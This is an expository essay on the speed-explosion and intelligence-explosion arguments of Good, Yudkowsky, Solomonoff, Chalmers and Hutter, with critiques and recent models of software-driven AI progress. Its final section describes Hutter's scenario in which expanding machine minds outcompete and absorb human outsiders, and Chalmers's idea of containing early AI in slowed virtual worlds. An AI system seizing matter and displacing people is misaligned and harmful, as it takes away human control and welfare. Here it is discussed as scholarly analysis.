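# Speed explosion and intelligence explosion in Chalmers and Hutter

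## The argument that computing speed could explode

A speed explosion is a runaway rise in the speed of machine thought, caused by machines that design faster machines. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level, as each generation of systems designs a more intelligent one. The two are different, though writers on the future of computing often call both "the singularity". A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human one does a thousand times as much thinking in a day, but that thinking is not necessarily better.

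The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, held that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each in principle happen without the other. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined a society of software minds living on ever faster computers and asked whether anyone inside or outside it would notice an intelligence explosion. Both adopted an argument from earlier writers that speed, at least, could explode. If that argument works, the question is whether enough speed would also increase intelligence.

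The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than that of a speed explosion. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. His argument, which does not involve clock speeds, is that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

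### Doubling on the designers' own clock

Good's argument has a gap, which the economist Robin Hanson pointed out in 1996 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Making minds smarter might get harder so quickly that each smarter designer takes longer than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thought he could go round the difficulty. Computer power doubles every two years, Yudkowsky (1996) replied, and so it doubles every two *subjective* years, and so it goes to infinity four years after computers that do research reach human equivalence. Nobody has to get any smarter: "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, and more loosely the speed of computers, doubles every couple of years.)

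Two days later Yudkowsky announced a web essay, "Staring into the Singularity", which gave the argument the form that Chalmers and Hutter both quote. The argument depends on a shift in what "two years" means. Computing speed first doubles every two years, then every two years of work, and then every two subjective years of work, with subjective time measured by how much thinking a mind has done. The essay justifies this shift by arguing that computers get faster because of researchers rather than a law of physics, so progress should be measured by how much research has happened instead of by calendar time. Hanson (1998) later copied the passage about researchers to the same list.

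Now let the researchers be programs running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one year by an outside clock, and the next two take six months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the researchers are about a thousand times faster than at the start. They have done twenty years of work in a little under four years of outside time, and the eleventh doubling will take another seventeen hours.

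Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, replaced the series with an equation. He imagined that the engineers at Intel, along with the economy around them, were uploads: software copies of human minds, running on the chips that the company makes. Let t be real time, s the speed of computers, and y the total subjective time that the researchers have lived through. Human brains run at a constant speed, so up to now y and t have advanced together, and the historical record fits "speed grows exponentially in calendar time" exactly as well as "speed grows exponentially in time spent on research". Yudkowsky preferred the research version on causal grounds. For uploads the two come apart, because subjective time passes at the rate s. With the constants scaled away,

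dy/dt = s = e^y

which has the solution

y = −ln(C − t)

where C is a constant set by the starting point. As t approaches C, the quantity C − t shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and y rises without limit. So the researchers live through an infinite amount of subjective time before the finite date C. The speed works out as s = 1/(C − t), which means that speed doubles every time the remaining time halves. This is the 1996 series again, made continuous. If one puts the two-year doubling back into the equation, the end comes about 2.9 years after human equivalence instead of four, since the researchers now benefit from each small improvement as it arrives.

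### Solomonoff's growing community

Chalmers and Hutter trace the speed argument further back, to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning. But Solomonoff (1985) modelled something rather different in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*.

His model begins once machines with roughly human problem-solving ability exist, and it has two moving quantities. The first, c, is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, in units that make the human community equal to 1. The other, x, is the computing power that a dollar buys, set to 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would buy a machine community as large as the human one in a year at the starting price. Then

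dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as the money can buy machines. In the second, the cost of computing falls at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists working on it. Solomonoff set A = (ln 2)/4, about 0.173, so that x would double every four years if the community stayed at its human size. That doubling time was his estimate of the trend in 1985.

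To combine them, note that the second equation gives dx = Acx dt, and the first gives x dt = dc/R. So dx = (A/R)c dc, and integrating from c = 1 and x = 1 yields x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R. Substituting this into the first equation leaves

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The square is what does the damage. A quantity that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially and never reaches infinity. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own square gets there on a definite date, for any positive R. Solomonoff gave three dates, and direct integration of his equation puts each of them slightly earlier:

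| Spending rate R | Solomonoff's figure | Direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.0 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.4 years |

The discrepancy is about a tenth of a year each time and makes no substantive difference. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, repeats the original figures. The timing depends only weakly on money. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the end by a factor of less than five, because the human computer scientists keep halving the price of computing in the meantime, until even a tiny budget can buy a great many machines.

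Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his generous stand-in for the computer science community, would then have cost a hundred billion. If the cost halves every four years, it falls to about a hundred million by 2025, when the model starts. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on gives R = 0.1, and growth in the model becomes infinite in 2036. Most of the growth comes late. The community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 to reach ten times its original size, but it passes a hundred times its original size after 10.9. Solomonoff did not believe growth would be infinite. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid somewhere near that point, and settled for a growth factor of at least 100.

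In this model the number of researchers explodes, because the variable c counts researchers and x is in effect a price. No machine ever thinks faster than another. Solomonoff's equations therefore describe what Chalmers calls a "population explosion", a rapid rise in the number of artificial researchers. Chalmers uses the phrase only in a footnote, as something that Solomonoff discusses as well. The same money could be spent on running a few researchers faster instead of running more of them, but the equations would give the same result, since they count a hundred researchers the same as one researcher at a hundred times the speed. In real research, as Yudkowsky remarked in 2008, ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. This is presumably because so much of the work has to wait for earlier work, and adding researchers mostly doesn't shorten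 a long chain of dependent steps the way running them faster does.

Hutter's usage is broader than either. He defines a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computational resources, which he shortens to "comp". This includes faster chips, cheaper chips, and the conversion of ever more matter into computers of fixed efficiency, in which case no single chip improves. The phrase can therefore mean that each thinker speeds up (Yudkowsky), that thinkers multiply because hardware gets cheaper (Solomonoff's mathematics), or that the total stock of computing grows by any means (Hutter), and an argument for one of these does not automatically support another.

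### Hanson's objections

Hanson (1996) replied briefly to Yudkowsky's 1996 post within a day. He wrote that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the claim that computer power doubles every two subjective years needed a more detailed argument than it had received.

Another member of the list, William Kitchen (1996), responded that the point about smartness didn't matter, because the scenario starts from computers with roughly human intelligence and speed alone is enough from there. That seems right as a defence of a speed explosion, but it doesn't show that a speed explosion would lead to Good's conclusion, where the exchange had started.

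Kitchen sided with Hanson on the doubling, and Hanson returned to it in 1998. If the pace of hardware progress depends on how much research effort goes into hardware, he argued, then the pace should have risen as the field grew. But over the previous half-century doubling times had not improved in proportion to the number of people at work, though he asked whether anyone had figures. Doubling the staff next year would hardly double the rate of progress, and a large computer research programme in 1700 could not have achieved very much. These points weaken Solomonoff's argument more than Yudkowsky's, because Solomonoff's second equation makes progress strictly proportional to headcount, whereas a defender of Yudkowsky can reply that faster researchers are more useful than extra ones. Still, as Hanson had pointed out in 1996, somebody has to show that two years of thinking produces a doubling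 and keeps producing one, and that had not changed.

Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He agreed that the scenario was not plausible, since nothing justified an endless run of eighteen-month doublings or the assumption that artificial researchers would have exactly human abilities. He kept it as a "least-case argument", reasoning that the real process should go faster because the scenario left out gains in intelligence. Hanson pointed out that a lower bound also needs defending, and that this one looked too optimistic about hardware. Hanson's argument is stronger, because leaving out one source of acceleration does not make an estimate cautious if the estimate overstates the source it relies on.

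By 2008 Yudkowsky had the equation, and he was even firmer that it was not a forecast. He wrote that it covers only faster minds and so leaves out the difficult and interesting part of the problem, because in practice someone would start altering the uploads to make them smarter. Chalmers notes that the 1996 essay was by then labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed its argument from hardware trends. The best-known version of the speed argument therefore reached philosophers after its author had abandoned it as a prediction. It survives as the conditional claim that computing speed would explode if thinking time is what limits chip progress.

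### What limits progress in chips

The argument assumes that designers would keep doubling computing speed every two years of their own time, and the evidence for this is the historical trend. Kitchen saw a problem with using that trend, because it was produced by a growing number of designers with improving tools. Chip designers in 1996 already had circuit simulators, automatic layout tools and design-rule checkers, all running on the previous generation of chips, and there were many more designers than a few decades earlier. If the doubling time stayed the same despite better tools and more people, the problem was presumably getting harder at about the rate that the effort grew. The trend therefore doesn't show that a fixed team would double speed every two years of its own time. Kitchen expected machine designers to produce much the same curve, perhaps with a shorter but still constant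 doubling time.

A thought experiment that Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 supports the opposite conclusion. He guessed that if Intel's engineers could only use computers from 1998, the next doubling would take nineteen months instead of eighteen, and that with sealed machines from 2018 it might take seventeen. If so, the engineers contribute far more than their computers do, and speeding up the engineers would have a much larger effect. Yudkowsky invited anyone from Intel to correct his guess. One commenter objected that modern processors could not even be simulated on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would wire many old machines together, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real obstacle. Another commenter thought the bottleneck was getting each new, smaller generation of circuits to work reliably.

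If that commenter was right, progress is limited by time in the factory. A wafer of advanced chips takes about three months to go through a fabrication plant, and a new plant takes years to build. AI systems now help engineers lay out circuits and write and check hardware designs, which shortens the thinking part of the cycle. They do much less to speed up deposition, etching and testing. Yudkowsky knew that his uploads would need to do physical work, and he assumed that robotics would supply sensors and manipulators that sped up along with the chips. If it didn't, he said, one should use the growth curve for sensors and manipulators instead of the one for chips. That is mathematically correct, but it amounts to conceding that the runaway depends on physical work accelerating as fast as thought. In the pure series, the uploads would have to design, manufacture and install the tenth generation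 of chips in thirty-four hours.

Computing speed does not become infinite at any finite date if part of each doubling time is fixed. If the first doubling takes two years, and six months of every doubling go to two passes through a factory that faster thinking cannot shorten, the intervals are 2, 1.25, 0.875 and 0.69 years, and they approach six months instead of zero. Ten doublings then take about eight years, compared with about four if the whole interval halves each time and twenty if it stays at two years. Progress is much faster than before, but it settles back into exponential growth. An explosion would require the fixed part to shrink towards zero as well, perhaps because simulation replaces experiments or factories become much faster, and none of the versions above argues that this would happen.

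Thought can end other delays, and faster researchers would end them sooner. Yudkowsky considered a ten-year stall in chip progress, ended by a hard-won breakthrough. Researchers running a thousand times faster than humans would do ten years of thinking in less than four days by an outside clock, so such a stall would barely slow the growth in computing speed.

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec (1999) also considered diminishing returns in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, starting from the equation Yudkowsky later used, with different letters. Moravec let W be the world's stock of knowledge and V the speed of computers, and supposed that each addition to W multiplies V, so that V = e^W. If computers then produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, dW/dt = V, and both quantities reach infinity in a finite time. Moravec thought the exponential "surely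 too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it, so he tried weaker relationships between V and W. Both quantities still reached infinity in a finite time when V grew only as the exponential of the square root of W, and even when V = W². With V = W, they grew only exponentially and never reached infinity.

Getting from W to a slightly larger W takes a time equal to the increment divided by V, and the total time is finite only if V grows enough faster than W for these times to have a finite sum. Sandberg describes the same threshold using growth at a rate proportional to a power of what has already accumulated. If the power is above one, the accumulated quantity becomes infinite at a finite date; if it is exactly one, growth is exponential; and if it is below one, growth is slower than exponential. The speed argument can therefore hold even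 with quite severe diminishing returns, provided that nothing outside the loop limits the speed, which is why the factory is the more serious objection.

A physical limit on computing speed would stop the doublings eventually, but it would not delay the ones that came before it. Chalmers accepts that there must be such a limit if current physics is right. Solomonoff had already observed that the trend depended on a succession of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, with only "faith based on performance of the past" that more would follow. If physics allowed just thirty more doublings, a factor of about a billion, the pure series would complete them all in about a tenth of a second less than four years. Chalmers and Hutter both think that present computers are nowhere near the limit, and neither needs speed to become infinite for his argument. Chalmers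 needs only that speed could go far beyond the human level in a relatively short time. Even with the slow factory in the loop, the machines reach a thousand times their starting speed in eight years.

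## Chalmers's case that speed and intelligence are separate

Chalmers called the two explosions logically independent. He also stipulated that an increase in speed, with no other relevant change, does not count as an increase in intelligence. Half of the independence claim is therefore true by definition, because a speed explosion in which nothing else changes cannot be an intelligence explosion, whatever the fast minds achieve. The other half, that intelligence could explode at constant speed, doesn't depend on the stipulation.

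Emulated brains are the clearest case of speed increasing without intelligence. After twenty doublings, Yudkowsky's uploaded chip engineers think about a million times faster than at the start, but each has the same insight and blind spots as before. Intelligence could also increase without speed if the hardware never changed, no program ran faster than the last, and each generation of programs took two years to write a successor that was 10% more intelligent. Neither case contains a contradiction, so speed and intelligence are logically independent.

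The claim leaves open how far one explosion would tend to cause the other. Chalmers thought that emulated brains on fast hardware might find a way to reach greater-than-human intelligence much sooner than ordinary humans would, even though better emulation does not make brains more intelligent past a certain point.

### Both explosions at once

Chalmers's example combines a speed explosion with an intelligence explosion. A machine takes two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every successor can do the same. As in the hardware-doubling scenarios, infinitely many generations fit into four years of outside time, so both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level.

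Physics presumably forbids the infinite version, so it is more informative to pick a finite target, say a hundredfold gain in intelligence. Since 1.1^48 is about 97 and 1.1^49 is about 107, that takes 49 generations. How long they last depends on what happens to speed:

| Speed | Sum, in years | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 49 × 2 | 98 years |
| Doubles every generation | 2 + 1 + ½ + … (49 terms) | just under 4 years |
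| Doubles until it is 1,024 times the start, then stops | 3.996 for the first ten generations + 39 × 2/1,024 | 4.07 years |
| Doubles, but six months of every generation go to a factory | 3 + 49 × ½ | 27.5 years |

The ceiling on speed costs less than a month.

If each generation gains 5% in intelligence instead of 10%, the machines need 95 generations instead of 49. At constant speed, that takes 190 years instead of 98. With speed capped at 1,024 times the start, the extra generations add about a month. If the gain is zero, the speed doublings finish on the same date but the machines are no more intelligent than at the start, so in this example the rise in intelligence comes from the 10% gain, and speed determines when it happens.

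An early date does not require faster hardware either. If each generation took one month from the outset, 49 generations would take just over four years, even if the hardware never improved.

### From AI to AI++

The combined example is an illustration, and Chalmers's actual argument does not rely on it. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

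1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

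Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution has already produced intelligence without foresight. For premise 2, he argues that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible, but emulated brains could help find a method that is.

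Chalmers supports premise 3, where the explosion happens, with a more careful version of Good's reasoning. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system AIₙ₊₁ is by definition a creation of AIₙ that exceeds it by at least δ. If every AIₙ produces an AIₙ₊₁, and enough steps of δ add up to superintelligence, then AI++ follows by induction. To make sure the steps add up, Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred. He suggests that a hundred generations or so might be enough, which for a hundredfold gain would require an improvement of only 4.7% each time.

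Chalmers's argument assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This assumption, the proportionality thesis, is meant to explain why every system should be able to produce a better one, by as large a margin. Chalmers calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

Chalmers's induction does not involve speed. He brings speed in afterwards to support the words "soon after". He argues that AI+ systems will probably run on hardware much faster than brains, so the later steps should go faster than the step from humans to AI+. The table shows why he wants this support, since at constant speed the machines end up just as intelligent but take ninety-eight years, which is hard to describe as "within decades".

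Separating speed from intelligence also helps explain what Chalmers means by "singularity". He distinguishes a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence both become infinite. For him the core sense is a moderate one, an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not it involves a speed explosion or any infinity. He doesn't argue for this choice at length, but it fits his other views. Physics probably rules out the strict sense, and he thought the main obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide. In his 2012 reply to commentators, he admitted some disappointment that the idea of all history converging on a single point had receded from the discussion.

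### Diminishing returns

Suppose that a 10% gain in intelligence lets the next designer achieve only a 5% gain, which leads to 2.5%, and so on. Then intelligence approaches

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

times its starting level. Speed is no help at all here. Machines that completed infinitely many generations in four years would still finish 21% more intelligent than they began.

If the gains shrink more slowly, with the nth gain equal to 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence can grow without limit, but a hundredfold increase takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. Those generations take less than four years in total if speed keeps doubling indefinitely, but about 10¹⁷ years if speed is capped at 1,024 times its starting value. The physical limit on speed therefore matters greatly here, though it made almost no difference when the gains were steady.

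The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the halving version of the objection in a commentary on Chalmers's paper. He called the argument unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, since every step must be at least δ. They do, but this moves the disagreement to the premise that each system produces the next. If the second gain is half the first, then AI₂ as Chalmers defines it never exists, and that premise is false.

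McDermott also objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that he needs extendibility only for the short step from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would keep finding new methods. He conceded that he had no conclusive argument. He called the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretted that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it.

Chalmers's positive case for the thesis is brief. He wrote in 2010 that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Turing, who helped to give the world the computer, when an average person would have produced nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. The argument also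 conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

Thorstad's last point is out of date, since AI systems now do a good deal of the work of building their successors, but his point about the early days of a field still stands. He cites an economic study of semiconductors, which found that output per unit of research effort fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, even as Moore's law held. Early progress is little evidence that growth will continue over the many generations an intelligence explosion requires.

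He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times in fifty years, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He reports that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If he is right, this supports one half of Chalmers's independence claim, that computing power can grow explosively while intelligence grows slowly.

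*Rebooting the singularity* defends the singularity hypothesis against recent philosophical critics by separating a weak version from a strong one. It argues that the objections are much less compelling against the weak version, which would be nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one.

### Which scale?

Whether progress in the chess example counts as linear or exponential depends on the scale, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly has exponentially improving odds against a fixed opponent.

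Chalmers had warned that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. If we instead score the machines that gain 10% per generation by one plus the base-ten logarithm of their intelligence, they start at 1 and reach only about 3 after 49 generations. Their gains shrink from 4.1% to 1.4% per generation, so the proportionality thesis fails on this measure even though the machines are the same.

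Changing the measure can also make levelling off look like an explosion. If we score the machines that level off at 1.21 by the reciprocal of their distance from that limit, their scores roughly double with every generation, forever. To prevent this, Chalmers admits only measures that match intuitive judgments of intelligence well enough for a high score to mean something like the gap between a human and a mouse. This is reasonable, but intuition is a rough guide to whether one machine is 10% more intelligent than another.

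Some people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, so Chalmers offers a second version of the argument that doesn't rely on it. This version requires a self-amplifying capacity G, such as programming ability. G′ is the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. G is self-amplifying if humans can create systems with more G than their own and if, from there on, G′ rises at least in proportion to G. The argument also requires a capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, that always rises at least a little when G rises enough. If both conditions hold, then, absent defeaters, both G and H explode.

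This version is easier to test, and it makes clear that runaway growth in programming ability matters only if other abilities also grow. It still has the problem of scale, because "in proportion" compares ratios, and putting the measure on a logarithmic scale can change them. A capacity with natural units would help, because "twice as much" would then have a definite meaning.

### Better software on the same chips

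Recent work uses such a unit, the efficiency of AI software, which is how much less computing a new system needs to do what an old one did. This work also turns the independence claim into the practical question of whether AI systems that improve AI software could set off an explosion with a fixed number of chips. Hutter thought such an explosion was implausible.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think the evidence, though preliminary, suggests that it is possible. Their model uses A for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour:

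dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra progress extra labour brings. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionately more labour, so E = kA and, with c = k^λ,

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

As in the speed models, growth accelerates if the power is above one, which means r = λ/β must be above one. At r = 1, software improves by the same percentage in each equal period of time, which is close to the proportionality thesis.

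Chan and colleagues take their estimates from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. On average λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before, compared with 50% in Yudkowsky's series. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

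These numbers are uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r extends well below 1. The data come from years when computing power was also growing fast, which probably makes software research look more productive than it would be on fixed hardware. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which has the opposite effect. The average λ is also odd, since growth models usually cap λ at 1 on the grounds that researchers duplicate one another's work. With the same r but λ = 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months, so the value of λ matters less than whether r is above 1.

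It is harder to say what is exploding. If A measures the efficiency of running AI, a higher A means more artificial researchers, and the model describes what Chalmers calls a population explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls it a "labour explosion" and notes that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. Developers could instead use the efficiency to run each researcher faster, since a program that needs half the computing can run at up to twice the speed on the same chip. An explosion driven by software alone, on fixed hardware, could therefore still be a speed explosion. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to weigh efficiency against new abilities in a single number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives them separate parameters: a 1% advance in technology raises the research that AI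 can do per unit of computing by η%, and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%.

Then there are the experiments. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and on fixed hardware they can't have more of it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a standard formula from economics, in which the pace of progress Y depends on computing K and mental labour L:

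Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. Hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit, and Y approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ):

| ρ | Maximum speed-up on fixed computing |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no ceiling |

Estimates from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, and at the lower end an explosion would stall almost immediately. Forethought, a research group, expects AI research to fall between −0.2 and 0, because the economic estimates cover the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter or faster, and because researchers with abundant labour could design better experiments and learn more from small ones. It puts the chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck at 10–40%, defining an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective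 training compute within a year without more hardware.

There is little direct evidence. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how four AI companies divided their spending between computing and staff as prices changed from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labour can readily replace computing and 0 if it cannot replace it at all. Their basic model gave 2.58, which implies no ceiling. When they assumed instead that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, the estimate was indistinguishable from 0, which implies that extra researchers would add nothing. Both estimates rest on 27 observations and the assumption that research computing was always a third of training computing.

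The main question is whether small experiments are good enough. More efficient software lets a company run more experiments of a given size, but it also makes the largest training runs more efficient, so the number of experiments at the frontier doesn't rise. Forethought replies that frontier-scale experiments became much scarcer over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. This is a good reply, though growth in the number of researchers and in total computing may have made up for the scarcity.

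Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that feedback probably outpaces diminishing returns, and it treats training time as the other main obstacle. Ord shows that a fixed minimum time per generation rules out infinite capability at a finite date, just as a fixed delay in the factory rules out infinite speed. Large training runs can take three months or more. Once generations stop getting shorter, the time needed to reach a given capability depends on the size of each gain. At three months per generation, Chalmers's 49 steps of 10% would take just over twelve years to pass a hundredfold increase, while twelve steps of 50% would take three years. Developers may be able to avoid some of the wait by improving a model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch.

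In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that a software explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it compresses more than ten years into the same time.

None of this appears to have begun in earnest. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would accelerate without further growth in computing or staff if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and is rising. They also separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, much as Chalmers separated G from H. If the broad abilities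 depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply, the narrow ones could keep accelerating while the broad ones do not.

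## Hutter's virtual society seen from outside and from inside

The growth models measure an explosion in doublings of software efficiency, for example, or in generations that each gain 10%. Hutter asked what people would see during one. He agreed with essentially all of Chalmers's analysis, but thought that Chalmers had avoided defining intelligence by arguing only that some capacities correlated with it might explode. Even if Chalmers is right about those capacities, his argument leaves open what a society of vastly intelligent beings would look like and whether anybody would recognise it.

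Hutter's thought experiment begins with a virtual world like Second Life, whose inhabitants are software minds that we can picture as uploaded humans. They cooperate, compete for resources and are intelligent enough to design a smarter next generation. The computing power behind their world grows as in the doubling series. Hutter doesn't need it to become infinite, because he thinks turning the whole planet into the best possible computers would be a reasonable approximation. Some people stay outside, with ordinary brains that run at ordinary speed.

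### Watching from outside

The insiders design the new computers, and robots in real factories build both the computers and better robots. The outsiders think too slowly to contribute much, and soon they are watching an enormous transformation of matter that they don't understand. Their fate then depends on how much matter the process uses.

In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers until it reaches the physical optimum, "computronium". The outsiders are safe, and for a while they can record events inside and play them back in slow motion. But they fall behind. Suppose that the insiders' speed follows the doubling series, and that one outsider watches everything from the first day at human speed:

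| Doublings completed | Years passed outside | Years lived inside | Viewer's lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 20 | 16 |

Outsiders who are sixteen years behind could still make sense of the society, much as someone who came home after sixteen years abroad would have some catching up to do but would recognise the place. The lag gets much worse if the chips then reach a physical limit and stay at 1,024 times human speed, because the insiders live through another thousand years in every outside year. Outsiders could skip most of the footage, as historians do, or divide it among a thousand viewers, though then nobody would have seen all of it.

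Hutter expects the recording technology to fail eventually as well. The main problem is speed, since the recorder has to write a thousand times faster than it did at the start. Storage is a smaller problem if the society stays the same size, because twenty years of inside life fill only five times as much space as four. Once the recorder can't keep up, the outsiders have only coarse statistical and thermodynamic readings, presumably of power consumption and heat. These might still show that something extreme was about to happen physically, but the process would look more like a black hole seen from a safe distance than like a society, and Hutter doubts that anyone would connect it with intelligence.

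The insiders could slow down and explain themselves, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount of information, even through a direct connection to a computer. The insiders would also find conversation tedious. At 1,024 times human speed, an outsider's ten-second question would last almost three hours for them, and after twenty doublings of speed, it would last about four months. People could add artificial parts to their brains to keep up, but these would do more and more of the thinking until the biological brain was superfluous and the outsider had in effect become an insider.

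All this assumes that the outsiders don't control the computer. Chalmers suggested in 2010 that people study early AI systems in virtual worlds, where they could turn down the clock speed if they disliked what they found. Outsiders could stop the lag from growing by slowing the clock, and insiders who couldn't see the outside world would not notice.

In an outward explosion, more and more matter becomes computers, but the computers don't get more efficient. The outsiders have to compete for that matter with minds more capable than their own, and Hutter thinks they would lose. They could flee for a while, but the virtual world could in principle expand at up to the speed of light, and would eventually destroy or absorb them. Present growth in computing is both inward and outward, since people build faster computers and more of them.

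In his blog post *Hutter on Singularity*, Hanson doubted that outsiders would lose their understanding or their land so abruptly. Foragers found it harder to understand farming societies as change there sped up, and farmers had the same trouble with industrial cities, but there was no sharp boundary at which understanding became impossible. Farmers displaced foragers quickly, but farmers have stayed on their land through many doublings of the industrial economy. If the new economy doesn't depend much on land, existing users might keep theirs for a great many of its doublings.

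These are fair points, though they may not give the outsiders much more time. Hutter cites Hanson's earlier suggestion that an economy of intelligent machines might double every month, in which case fifty doublings would take about four years. The outsiders' understanding might fade gradually but still quickly, since in the doubling series the insiders go from twice to a thousand times human speed in just under two years.

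### Living inside

The insiders' experience depends on how much computing power there is and what the society does with it. If the amount is fixed, they can copy objects easily but cannot build a faster computer, because every virtual computer runs on the same real one. They still have inventions, fashions and art. If they know how their world works, they do not need to search for a theory of everything. Hutter allows for sudden upheavals or collapses in such a society but doubts that its intelligence would explode. The recent estimates of software progress make that judgment less secure.

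If computing power grows and all of it is used to run the whole virtual world faster, both minds and surroundings, the insiders can't tell, because their clocks speed up exactly as much as they do. If they can observe the real world, they see it slow down. At 1,024 times human speed, one day outside lasts nearly three years for them. People outside look slower but not less intelligent. As the speed goes to infinity, the outside world appears to come to a halt, and an endless future for the insiders fits into a finite time outside.

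Hutter points out that the virtual society is the reverse of falling into a black hole. An astronaut who falls in crosses the horizon and reaches the centre in a finite time by her own watch, but a distant observer sees her slow down forever and never cross. In the virtual society, the insiders experience infinite time while only a finite amount passes for an outside observer.

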